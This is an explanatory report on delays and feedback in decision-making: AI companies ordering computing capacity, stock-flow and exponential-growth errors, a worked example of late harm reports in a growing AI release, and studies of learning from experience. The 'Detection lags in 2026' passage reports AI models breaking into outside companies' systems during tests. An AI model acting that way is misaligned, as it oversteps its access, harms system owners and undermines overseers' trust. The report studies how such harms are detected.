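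OpenAI's sales are more direct evidence. At the end of November 2026 its annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. People familiar with the figures blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Two months is a short time, and some of the expected customers may have gone to competitors, in which case total demand for computing has not fallen. But the shortfall shows that one disappointing release can undermine a forecast that supports multi-year commitments.

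A shortage now does not rule out a surplus later. In Sterman's experiment, the orders that participants placed during the shortage caused the surplus that followed. Amodei, Altman and AMD could all be right about 2026, and the industry could still have too much capacity in 2028.

### Comparison with the laboratory task

The table compares Sterman's investment experiment with the position of a large AI company.

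| Condition | Investment experiment | AI capacity orders, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | One period, longer when the industry is overloaded | 12–18 months for computing, up to seven years for some power |
| Effect of own orders | Always add to demand and can delay delivery | Add to queues and prices, and attract users through better models |
| View of the supply line | Complete | Own contracts only |
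| Demand | Rises once, then stays constant | Has grown several-fold a year |
| Cost of mistakes | Surplus and shortage count equally | Shortage loses sales, surplus can bankrupt the company |
| Cancelling an order | Impossible | Possible under some contracts |
| Help | One person working alone | Staff, forecasts and lenders |

The first three rows suggest that AI companies face a problem at least as hard as the participants did, but the last two suggest that the companies are better equipped to handle it. Lenders and analysts may notice double-ordering that an individual would miss, though they can also share the company's optimism.

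The growth rate of demand matters most, because fast growth hides over-ordering. Suppose a company has twice the capacity it needs. If demand triples every year, customers will fill the surplus in less than eight months. If demand grows by 25% a year, filling it takes about three years, and the company pays for idle machines throughout. AI companies could have ordered carelessly for several years without a visible penalty, and a slowdown would expose all the excess at once.

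### Error or reasoned bet

Some evidence suggests that at least one company thinks carefully about how much computing capacity it orders. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.6 times in a year, close to the fivefold growth that Amodei had said would ruin a company that had ordered enough capacity for tenfold growth. Anthropic could absorb the slowdown because it had not ordered that much.

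Anthropic's orders also roughly fit its own revenue forecast. It expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it earned about $1.82 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, the forecast would require about $107 billion of computing a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts in the table above will cost an average of $103 billion a year, and smaller deals will add to that. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI contract, which accounts for more than a third of the $103 billion. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. However, the match between orders and forecast is reassuring only if the forecast is sound, and Anthropic may have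 raised its forecast to justify the orders.

A race gives companies another reason to order heavily. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested to Amodei that a company gains by buying a trillion dollars of computing if its competitor does. Amodei agreed that there was some gain, but said that the competitor might go bankrupt first. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. If being first is worth enough, a company could reasonably order more than its expected sales justify. Every competitor can reason the same way, and together they would build too much even if none of them misjudged its own position. This resembles the tragedy of the commons that Sterman described, except that the companies would know what they were doing.

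A later surplus would therefore not prove that executives had made the mistake Sterman described, nor would a lasting shortage prove that they had ordered wisely. A better test, based on his ordering rule, is whether a company with an unchanged forecast orders less when it already has more on the way. Outsiders could check this if they had the date and content of each forecast and order. A company ordering to keep up in a race would instead respond to rivals' announcements, even when its own forecast had not changed. OpenAI's memo may reflect this motive, since it compares the 30 gigawatts OpenAI plans for 2030 with the seven or eight that Anthropic plans for the end of 2027. Those dates are years apart, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is ahead.

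There is too little public information to run the full test. Anthropic signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments between the end of June and its October filing, while its quarterly growth was slowing. It could have been neglecting its supply line, or its forecast for 2028 and beyond, when much of the new capacity arrives, could have held steady. The evidence should be clearer in 2027, when more Broadcom capacity arrives and Anthropic can give up the computing it rents from SpaceXAI. If growth stays slow, a company that takes its supply line into account would give notice on the rented computing or cut new orders before the Broadcom chips were running.

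## How can growth and late reports mislead someone supervising a release?

While a release is growing fast, reports of harm will usually lead a supervisor to underestimate the risk, because today's reports come from people who joined weeks ago, when there were far fewer users. For the same reason, reports may keep climbing for weeks after the supervisor stops the growth. To allow for this delay, a supervisor has to work out how a total changes as things are added and removed, and estimate exponential growth. In experiments, many well-educated people did both badly. Those experiments used bathtubs, shops, rows of numbers and an epidemic, so they apply to AI releases only by analogy.

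### Misreading a total

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, designed the bathtub test on which business students averaged 46%. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres and drains at 50 litres a second. The tap alternates between 75 and 25 litres a second, starting at 75 and switching every four seconds, so the water rises steadily to 200 litres, then falls back to 100. Some students were given the same numbers as cash entering and leaving a firm's bank account.

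Another of their tests adds a delay. A factory's orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week, and production takes four weeks to respond. Until then the factory ships 1,000 more units a week than it makes, so its stock shrinks. Production then has to exceed 11,000 for a while to rebuild the stock. Similarly, a team with a backlog of harm reports can't reduce it by handling reports only as fast as new ones arrive.

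Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, simplified the problem further by removing the delay. They showed participants a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of a half-hour, and asked when the most people were entering, when the most were leaving, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. The last two questions require no calculation. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. After that it loses about twice as many people as it had gained, so it is emptiest at the end.

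The 173 participants were graduate students on an MIT course. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% correctly found the minutes when the most people entered and left the store, so they could read the graph. Only 44% found when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The store was filling fastest then, but the number of people inside kept rising for another five minutes.

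Cronin and colleagues call this error stock-flow failure. They ran further experiments to test simpler explanations, such as a confusing graph, an unfamiliar setting or a lack of effort.

| Version of the task | Participants | Found when the store was fullest | Found when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30-minute line graph | 173 MIT students | 44% | 31% |
| 12-minute line graph | 63 MIT students | 52% | 41% |
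| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 MIT students | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table of numbers | 78 MIT students | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written out in sentences | 59 MIT students | 47% | 42% |
| Water in a bathtub instead of shoppers | 13 Carnegie Mellon students | 23% | 31% |
| Distance between two cars | 16 Carnegie Mellon students | 38% | 31% |
| Free to leave once correct (first attempt) | 32 George Mason students | 16% | 13% |
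| After practising on an easier example | 37 George Mason students | 27% | 38% |

The universities' students differed, so the fair comparisons are within each university. At MIT, a shorter graph did not clearly help. Students did somewhat better with the bar graph than with the line graph, but the difference could be due to chance. At Carnegie Mellon, the bathtub and car versions were no easier than the store version, but the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up.

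The students who could leave early had a good reason to think hard, because they might otherwise have to stay for an hour, but they did no better than a group with no such reward. After a wrong answer, they were told only that it was wrong and could try again. On average they needed 4.6 attempts to get both questions right, and nearly a fifth were still giving wrong answers when the hour ended.

In the easy practice example, an empty store gained ten people a minute and lost five, and participants wrote down how many were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen of the 37 got it wrong. Most of them wrote 5 for every minute, which is the net flow, instead of the stock, which is 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

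In a final experiment, 282 MIT students saw graphs of people entering and leaving and drew the number inside. Of these students, 54% drew the right shape. The share was 83% when both flows were constant but 19% when arrivals rose in an S-shaped curve above constant departures. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the arrivals or of the difference between arrivals and departures. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, which means assuming that a total follows the same pattern as the flow into it.

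The habit of assuming that a total follows the same pattern as the flow into it works in some cases. A total that grows by a fixed percentage each period has the same shape as its flow, so the habit can mislead people who first learn about a system while it is growing. It fails as soon as the growth changes. The United States' national debt, for example, keeps rising when the annual deficit shrinks, because any deficit adds to it.

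### Underestimating growth that multiplies

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. People tend to underestimate it, and psychologists have studied this tendency, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980. When Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people in 1975 to continue a similar series, nine out of ten gave less than half the correct figure.

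The answers followed a pattern. People extended the series at a steady rate, but the rate was far too low. Let the true growth factor per period be e^*b*, so that a larger *b* means faster growth. The answers fit a factor of

α × e^(β × *b*),

where α is about 1 and β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, a person would put the index at about 400 in 1980.

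If a release's users double every week, there will be 32 times as many after five weeks. By the same figures, a person who takes a fifth of the growth into account would expect only twice as many, and one who looks at a graph and takes 4% of the growth into account would expect about 15% more.

Seeing a longer history does not improve people's forecasts of exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends accurately and with little bias but underestimated exponential ones when the points were scattered. Weekly figures from a real release would also be scattered.

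Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested this bias during the coronavirus epidemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, they asked Americans recruited online to guess the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had roughly the right idea of the epidemic's size but thought it was growing much more slowly than it was. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. In a survey of German students the same year, reported in *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth.

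Participants had to recall or estimate the case numbers for March, so their guesses reflect how closely they had followed the news as well as how well they understood growth. Someone who understood growth perfectly but had not followed the news closely would tend to guess a flatter line. The number series are better evidence of that understanding, because participants had all the figures in front of them.

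People who make these mistakes tend not to notice. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer report that participants in a paid experiment greatly overestimated how accurate their answers to growth problems were. They distinguish errors in understanding from errors of arithmetic, and only the latter can be fixed with a pocket calculator. Spreadsheets should spare an AI company's staff the arithmetic errors, but a spreadsheet will still give a poor answer if the person who fills it in assumes that users will grow by a fixed number each week.

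These answers are not necessarily errors, because nothing grows exponentially for ever and a person who guesses low may expect the growth to slow down. An AI service with 80,000 users that doubled every week would have more users than there are people on Earth within 17 weeks. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but a supervisor cannot assume that. A supervisor who expects growth to slow will eventually be right, but by then the service may have grown for several weeks beyond what its staff had prepared for.

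In 2026, Anthropic grew faster than it had planned and OpenAI grew more slowly than it had planned. Neither result is good evidence of the bias, because revenue depends on much besides how well someone can extrapolate a curve.

### What a change of wording or format does

Part of the error depends on how the growth is presented. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series so that the numbers fell instead of rising. For example, population growth can be shown as fewer square miles per person, and a growing crime rate as less time between crimes. In their experiment, 35 students in Utrecht saw five years of a falling series and predicted its value five years later. The typical student took between 54% and 65% of the growth rate into account, up from about 20% with a rising series. The best quarter predicted about as well as a correct calculation would, while the weakest quarter hardly improved.

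The result is also evidence against the common explanation that people extend a curve by drawing a straight line. A straight line through a fast-falling series soon reaches zero, so people who drew one would have overestimated the fall, but most underestimated it. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that a falling series helps because the large changes have already happened and the remaining answers lie between the last number and zero.

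A supervisor could use the same trick. If a team has 80 hours a week for reports and the number of reports goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, the time for each report falls from eight hours to four, two and one. Tracking hours per report makes it easier to see that the team is about to run out of time.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested wording used during the epidemic. With either of two commonly used wordings, most participants drastically underestimated how many cases a measure would prevent. They did better when they read a doubling time, such as "doubles every three days", than when they read the equivalent growth rate, "grows by 26% a day". When the question was how much time a measure would gain, the typical participant answered correctly.

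*Intuition and exponential growth* reports similar results for a highly educated group who knew about the bias. They still vastly underestimated the effect of slowing growth, though less so when growth was expressed as doubling times. Lammers and colleagues also got larger forecasts by asking people to estimate in steps. All participants knew that cases were doubling every three days. Those who estimated the number for every third day gave a figure for day 15 that was 173% higher than the figure from those who estimated only day 15.

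Evidence on graphs is less clear. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. The University of Salzburg's *COVID 19 how to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth* reports that psychologists there found such graphs can make growth understandable. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* found that both linear and logarithmic scales can strongly distort how people read the data if the scale does not suit the situation. A manager who mistakes a logarithmic graph for a linear one could take weekly doubling for a gentle, steady rise.

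In the department store problem, using a table instead of a line graph mostly changed which mistake people made. Among those who misjudged when the store was fullest, 44% of the people with a line graph picked the moment when it was filling fastest. Only 3% of those with a table did, because they would have had to find that moment by subtraction. More than half of the people who got it wrong with a table answered that the data did not settle the question. They may have noticed that the table does not give the number of people in the store at the start, but that number does not affect when the store is fullest.

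Wording therefore seems to matter more for judging exponential growth than for judging accumulation. The typical person can judge growth well when asked the right question, but no format in Cronin and colleagues' experiments led more than 69% of highly trained students to correctly identify when a store was fullest.

### A release that doubles every week

Growth and late reports combine when a company expands a release while harm takes time to come to light. Suppose a company gives a new assistant to 10,000 people, and the number of users doubles each week. One user in a thousand gets bad advice on their first day. The harm shows three weeks later, and every harmed user reports it. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real numbers would vary by chance around the averages.

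At the end of the third week there are 80,000 users and 10 reports, or 1.25 reports for every 10,000 users. But all 10 reports come from the first 10,000 users, because the other 70,000 joined too recently for any damage to show. The true risk is 10 in 10,000, eight times the apparent rate.

If the doubling continued, this mistake would be hard to spot. A week later there would be 160,000 users and 20 reports, which is again 1.25 reports for every 10,000 users. A supervisor would see reports growing in proportion to users and could reasonably call the rate stable.

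Suppose the 10 reports worry the supervisor, who stops new sign-ups at the end of the third week. Everyone who already has the assistant keeps it. Staff can clear 15 reports a week.

| Weeks since release | Users | New reports | Reports so far | Reports per 10,000 users | Waiting at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (sign-ups stop) | 80,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 0 |
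| 4 | 80,000 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 80,000 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 7 | 80,000 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Another 70 reports arrive after the sign-ups stop, in weekly batches of 10, 20 and 40. They come from the supply line, which here is the people who have already had the bad advice but have not yet felt its effects. In the week when the supervisor acted, the staff could handle 50% more reports than were coming in. Three weeks later, 30 reports are waiting, and the staff need two more weeks to clear them.

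Someone who judged the decision by its results would draw the wrong conclusion at almost any point. In the fifth and sixth weeks, reports rise faster than before, which suggests that stopping sign-ups did nothing or made matters worse. Reports per user rise eightfold, although neither the assistant nor its users have changed. If engineers had updated the assistant in the fourth week, people would probably blame the update. In the seventh week reports stop, and whatever the company did in the sixth week would seem to have stopped them.

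Reports follow sign-ups with a three-week delay, so they keep rising for three weeks after sign-ups level off. Someone who assumed that a total follows the same pattern as the flow into it would expect both to level off at the same time.

Whether a stronger step would have helped depends on when the harm occurs. If it occurs on the first day of use and only shows later, the company would still get all 70 reports after switching the assistant off for everyone, and could only warn the people affected. But if the harm comes from three weeks of use, as it might when someone gradually comes to depend on bad advice, switching the assistant off at the end of the third week would prevent all 70, while stopping sign-ups alone would prevent none. The first 10 reports look the same in both cases, so the supervisor has to ask the users what happened and when.

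The size of the understatement depends on how the delay compares with the time that users take to double:

true risk ÷ apparent risk = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

If reports arrive three weeks late, the true risk is eight times the apparent risk when users double weekly, twice the apparent risk when they double every three weeks, and only about a fifth higher when they double every twelve weeks. Monitoring that works well for an established product can therefore badly underestimate the risk of a fast-growing new one.

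The correction is easy if the supervisor knows the delay. Dividing the reports by the number of people who joined at least three weeks ago gives 10 in 10,000. Guessing a delay of two weeks instead of three would mean dividing by 20,000, which would halve the estimate.

Real delays also vary from person to person, so reports understate harm by less than the average delay would suggest. If half the harms showed at once and half after six weeks, the average would still be three weeks, but the supervisor would see just over half of the harms at any time instead of an eighth. The supervisor could still be misled if the slower harms were the serious ones. For example, a rude answer brings a complaint the same day, while a bad investment can take months to lose money.

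### When nobody has reported anything

Suppose instead that the company reaches 80,000 users with no reports. A simple statistical rule is that if *n* people have been exposed to a risk and none has been harmed, the risk is probably below 3 divided by *n*. The rule works because, at exactly that risk, all *n* people would escape harm only about 5% of the time.

Only 10,000 of the 80,000 users joined early enough for harm to show, so the correct limit is 3 in 10,000. Using all 80,000 gives a limit of 3 in 80,000, or about 0.4 in 10,000, which is too low. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, about 24 of the 80,000 users would already have suffered harm that nobody yet knows about.

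If harm takes three weeks to appear, a company that kept the assistant at 10,000 users for those three weeks would have learned as much about its safety as one that grew to 80,000, and would have exposed 70,000 fewer people. The extra users provide evidence only if the company waits for their harms to appear. If a staged release continues to grow at that rate, each decision is based on evidence from a group one-eighth the size of the current one.

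The limit also assumes that everyone harmed reports it. Some people will not connect their loss with the assistant, and others will see no point in complaining. If only one in ten reports the harm, the limit rises to 3 in 1,000.

### Detection lags in 2026

In 2026, some harmful events took much longer than three weeks to come to light. Google's Gemini models entered the systems of outside companies during tests in May, and the public learned of it in September. Anthropic found intrusions by its Claude models after reviewing 141,000 test runs, and disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September.

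These cases concern AI directly, but the models were in the companies' own tests, with no crowd of new users, so the worked example's eightfold understatement does not apply. Four months passed before the public found out, though Google's staff may have discovered the intrusions sooner. The four-month lag is what matters for a regulator or customer who relied on the announcement, and tests run in June, July and August carried the same risk if their setup had the same fault. If users of a public product doubled every month, a four-month lag would make the risk look one-sixteenth of its true size.

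Anthropic's case also shows a limit of waiting for reports. In the worked example, the people who were harmed told the company. When a company's model enters someone else's system, the owner may never report it, perhaps because they haven't noticed, so the company has to search its own records. Checking a small sample would probably miss the problem. If five runs out of 141,000 had gone wrong, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have less than a 4% chance of finding any.

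## Does experience correct these errors?

Experience usually raises people's scores, but it often leaves the underlying mistakes in place. People learn best when results arrive quickly and the same situation recurs many times under the same rules. In one large test, people who ran a simulated company five times earned far more by the end but showed no sign of handling strong feedback loops better. All the experiments used simulated firms, projects or puzzles, so the findings apply to AI decisions only by analogy. The one closest to AI safety used a game about investing in cybersecurity.

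### Fifty years in charge of a new product

Paich and Sterman studied whether practice corrects the misperception of feedback in a situation familiar from business history. A new product spreads by word of mouth, sales drop once most potential customers own one, and companies that built capacity for the peak lose money. Atari's annual sales rose from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion, but the video-game maker lost $539 million in 1983 as its markets became saturated.

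The 122 participants were students in a system dynamics course at MIT's management school. About three-quarters were studying for an MBA, and a tenth were mid-career managers. Each ran a company for 40 simulated quarters and set a price and a capacity target every quarter, against one computer-run competitor with identical costs. Capacity took an average of four quarters to reach the target, whether the participant was expanding or cutting.

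Customers came through marketing and word of mouth, and some owners bought replacements. Word of mouth formed a reinforcing loop, which participants could speed up by building faster or charging less, since both got the product to more people. Unit production costs also fell by 20% each time the company's total output doubled, which made rapid expansion tempting.

Paich and Sterman varied the strength of word of mouth and the share of owners who bought a replacement each quarter. Both ranged from half to double their normal values across five markets, and nearly all participants played all five. With strong word of mouth and few replacements, sales climb steeply, peak early and collapse. With weak word of mouth and frequent replacements, sales rise gently and barely fall.

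The participants had good conditions for learning. They saw the results of every decision immediately, could graph the whole history of the game, and faced no random events. They had ten days to finish, earned bonus marks for profit, and kept a graded log of their strategy. Over five games, each of them gained fifty years of simulated experience and made nearly 200 pairs of decisions.

### How a simple rule did better

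Paich and Sterman compared the participants' profits with those of a benchmark rule that set capacity by a short formula:

target capacity = 0.5 × *D* × (1 + *g*)^2.88 × (*B* ÷ *C*)^0.83

Here *D* is the whole industry's sales last quarter, *g* is the latest growth rate of those sales, *B* is the company's unfilled orders and *C* is its capacity. The price was always unit cost plus 25%. Suppose the industry sold 200,000 units last quarter, sales grew by 20%, and the company's orders match its capacity. Half the market is 100,000 units, and the growth term raises the target to about 169,000 to allow for growth before the new capacity arrives. The rule doesn't account for the size of the market, so it keeps adding capacity until sales have begun to fall. Paich and Sterman called the rule naive and expected any sensible person to score at least as well.

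On average, participants earned less than 24% of the rule's profit. The rule earned more in 492 of the 565 games. In the market with the strongest loops, participants lost an average of $121 million, while the rule made $229 million. In the market with the weakest loops, participants made $605 million and the rule made $922 million.

According to one participant's log of their first game in the hardest market, they planned to grow at the pace of the market. As orders outran capacity, they raised the capacity target to 500,000 units and vowed never to add more, then made the same vow at 1 million and again at 1.5 million. The target eventually reached 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12, but capacity kept rising until it reached 3.7 million in quarter 18, just as orders hit their lowest point. By quarter 21 the company had lost $475 million.

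Paich and Sterman chose the benchmark's values, 2.88 and 0.83, by searching for those that earned the most across the same five markets. First-time players had no such information, so part of the gap reflects hindsight, as it did in the beer game. But the rule beat 83% of participants in their fifth game, when they had already seen four of the five markets. The rule also used the same values in every market, so hindsight does not easily explain why participants fell further behind it as the loops grew stronger.

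### Better scores without better understanding

Participants earned 13% of the benchmark profit in their first game and 63% in their fifth. The share who beat the rule rose from under 4% to 17%. The overall figure of 24% is an estimate from a statistical model, not a simple average of the five games. Average profit was no higher in the fifth game than in the fourth.

Paich and Sterman had expected two kinds of improvement. People might learn surface facts, such as how high demand went last time, which would help about equally in every market. They might also learn the structure, meaning how the loops and delays produce the boom and the collapse. This would help most where the loops were strongest, so the gap between easy and hard markets would shrink with practice.

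Statistical tests showed no sign that the harm done by strong word of mouth or rare replacement faded over the five games. Results varied so much from game to game that the tests could have missed a small improvement, but they probably would have detected a large one.

To find out what participants had learned, Paich and Sterman estimated how strongly each person's capacity target followed different pieces of information. They used a general form of the benchmark formula that also allowed for a fixed idea of market size a person might bring to the game. This general formula explained 87% of the variation in capacity targets in the average game.

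| What the capacity target followed | First game | Fifth game | Benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current industry demand | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Recent growth in demand | −0.06 | 0.09 | 2.88 |
| Unfilled orders relative to capacity | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Capacity aimed for from the start (units) | about 300,000 | about 900,000 | none |

A weight of 0.49 means that when demand was 10% higher, the participant's target was about 5% higher. By the fifth game, the same difference raised the target by only 3%, so participants had come to respond less to current demand. The capacity they had in mind from the start tripled, because they remembered how large earlier markets had become. They learned to react more to unfilled orders. But when sales grew by 20% in a quarter, the rule raised its target by 69% to allow for the delay, while the average participant in the fifth game raised theirs by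 less than 2%.

Participants' pricing hardly changed. They rarely raised prices when they could not fill their orders, although a higher price would have earned more and slowed the boom. Many cut prices to match the competitor even while customers were waiting for deliveries.

In a typical plan for the last game, one participant expanded quickly to about 2 million units, the expected level of replacement sales, and kept capacity there until quarter 30, although orders passed 5 million. Paich and Sterman call such a strategy ballistic because the player aims once and then largely ignores where the market goes. This was a reasonable choice for someone who could not forecast the boom, and it helps explain why scores rose. However, it worked only because all five markets had the same number of potential customers. A company that ordered chips for a new AI service based on how many users the last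 one attracted would have no guarantee that the two markets were the same size.

### Stronger loops and longer delays

In an earlier experiment, Diehl varied the strength of a feedback loop separately from its delay. Participants adjusted a factory's production over 30 periods to keep its inventory on target, while sales varied partly at random and partly in response to their own production. Diehl changed the strength and direction of that response, and its delay was zero, two or four periods. He told participants which of the 13 combinations they faced.

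The score was the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, so a perfect player would get 1. Participants averaged 0.70 when their production had no effect on sales, about 0.61 when the link had a strength of 0.3 in either direction, and 0.48 when the strength was 0.6. They improved with practice, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference. Only nine people finished the experiment, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The delay also applied only to the side effect on sales, while changes in production reached the inventory directly. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) revisits how such feedback affects decisions.

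Delays do more damage when they hide the main benefit of a choice. *Credit Assignment* (2023) describes the difficulty of learning from a long series of decisions when the outcome appears only at the end. The learner has to work out which of many earlier steps deserves the credit or the blame. Managers also have to divide time and money between activities that produce results at different speeds. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, illustrates this problem with factory managers who can spend time on production now or on work with later results.

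*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* tested whether delay draws people towards quick returns. Each participant decided how much to pay staff in a simulated service firm and how to organise their work. One good strategy was to keep pay low and the work simple and standardised. The other was to pay more and build a skilled workforce. This earned 50% more in the long run, but moving towards it reduced profits at first because the costs came before the benefits.

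The researchers recruited 859 people online, excluded about two-thirds with a strict test of attention and understanding, and analysed the 249 who finished attentively. Participants practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters each, then chose the strategy they thought best for the long term. Some faced short delays and others long ones, and for some the results also varied at random.

With long delays, participants chose lower pay and simpler work, and their firms earned less. Delay reduced performance about twice as much as random variation did. Random variation reduced performance only when delays were short, perhaps because people who had to wait for results were already learning little from them. Delay, random variation and personal characteristics such as age and education together accounted for only 7% of the differences in performance.

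*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports two experiments with a simulated service firm and extends the finding to experienced managers. Longer delays led both managers and members of the public to favour options with rapid returns. Delay and uncertainty also led people to keep the strategy they initially believed in. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than the public when the firm did not work the way they expected.

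Delayed feedback may also make strategies more alike, because people who start with similar beliefs and learn little from results will end up making similar choices. By analogy, if several AI companies test their models for about the same length of time, that may reflect their leaders' shared assumptions and is weak evidence that the length is right.

A person who learns little in such a task might be making sensible use of poor information. Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec (2021) tested this in *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* with a series of experiments that separated the possible explanations. People did poorly even with complete information, and the researchers concluded that the cause was behavioural, not rational learning in a difficult environment.

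### Experienced managers

Years of real work might teach the structure even if practice in a game is too short to do so. In *The Experience Trap*, Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Van Wassenhove (2008) tested several hundred project managers on a simulated software project, which they had to finish on time and within budget with as few defects as possible.

One of them had begun by developing scientific software for NASA and had since overseen increasingly complex projects. This manager started with four engineers, concentrated on writing software, and at first made quick progress. When the project grew beyond the original estimate, the manager kept the team small, so the engineers worked harder, made more mistakes and began to leave. New staff took time to find and train, and errors that nobody had looked for early on accumulated. The project finished late, over budget and full of defects, which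 was typical according to Sengupta and colleagues.

The managers rated the game's likeness to their real projects at 4.32 out of 5, from which Sengupta and colleagues inferred that the managers had not learned from those projects either. This inference is open to challenge, since a game can feel familiar and still leave out what a good manager relies on. In the Eight to Late blog post *Do project managers learn from experience?* (2008), a writer with experience of such simulations objects that games omit personal relationships and office culture. The writer adds that a shrewd manager on a real project would find missing information through informal conversations.

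The blog also describes separate simulations behind the article. In one, the project's requirements grew and managers had to decide how many people to hire. Their decisions got worse as new staff took longer to arrive or to become useful. *Coping with staffing delays in software project management* (Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Bosley, 1999) had studied the same two delays in a laboratory experiment. In another, the project's scope changed after it began. Managers were free to revise their goals, but none did.

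Some managers played the main game again after receiving feedback and made the same mistakes, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Experience Trap*, an interview with two of the researchers. The two blamed the feedback managers get at work, which includes plenty of reports but seldom connects an action with its outcome. They also blamed a business culture that discourages managers from renegotiating a target even when they know it is unrealistic.

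Showing that experience doesn't help requires comparing experienced managers with beginners, who might do even worse. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) made this comparison in a game about building up a company's defences against cyberattacks, and experienced managers did no better than inexperienced players. Most players reacted to attacks after they happened, which works only when defences take effect quickly. When defences take time to build, a manager has to invest before there is any sign of trouble.

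An AI company preparing safeguards for a model faces a similar problem, and of these experiments, this one is the closest to a release decision. The resemblance is limited because a cyberattack usually does visible damage to the company that failed to prevent it, while much of the harm from an AI model falls on other people.

### When practice does help

The best evidence that people can learn comes from the beer game. In Fu and Gonzalez's *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, 20 people each played 20 games of 52 weeks as the distributor, making 1,040 ordering decisions per person. Beer took at least three weeks to arrive. A computer ran the other three positions and passed on steady orders without exaggerating them. Customer demand rose from four cases a week to eight, fell to four and then two, and returned to four. The timing of each change varied by up to two weeks from game to game.

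In a second experiment, 20 other people played the same games without seeing figures they did not need, such as how much stock the retailer, wholesaler and factory had.

| Average cost of a game | Game 1 | Game 11 | Game 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information on screen | $372 | $153 | $91 |
| Only relevant information | $218 | $157 | $86 |

Costs fell by three-quarters in the first experiment. Players with less clutter on the screen started much better, but by about the tenth game the two groups were level. Fu and Gonzalez suggest that it took players about ten games to work out which information mattered.

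Half of the players in the first experiment thought aloud during games 1, 11 and 20. Over those games, their average number of references to the supply line rose from 2.1 to 6.6, and to future events from 0.5 to 7. References to their own stock and unfilled orders fell from 16.9 to 5.3. This is better evidence of structural learning than anything in the new-product experiment, because players began to use information that Sterman found most people ignored. Fu and Gonzalez conclude that people can learn to control such systems, and cite air traffic controllers as experts who do so in real life.

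But some of the improvement was surface learning. Demand followed the same sequence in every game, so practised players knew that a rise was coming in the first weeks and a fall later. They would refer to the future more often even if they understood delays no better. The players' orders also had no effect on what customers bought, whereas in Paich and Sterman's game and Sterman's investment experiment, people's own orders created much of the trouble. Fu and Gonzalez did not test the practised players on a market that behaved differently, which would have separated surface learning from a better understanding of delays.

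People seem to learn little from repetition without useful feedback. *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) tested people on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time. People who received a score improved over repeated attempts and carried the skill over to related puzzles. People without feedback did not improve consistently. The puzzle has fixed rules and can be scored at any point, which makes it unusually favourable to learning.

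### What AI decisions offer for learning

Fast feedback, frequent repetition and stable rules are present to different degrees in these experiments.

| Task | Speed of results | Repetition | Rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer game with computer partners | Weekly, with deliveries after three weeks or more | 20 games | Same throughout | Costs fell by three-quarters |
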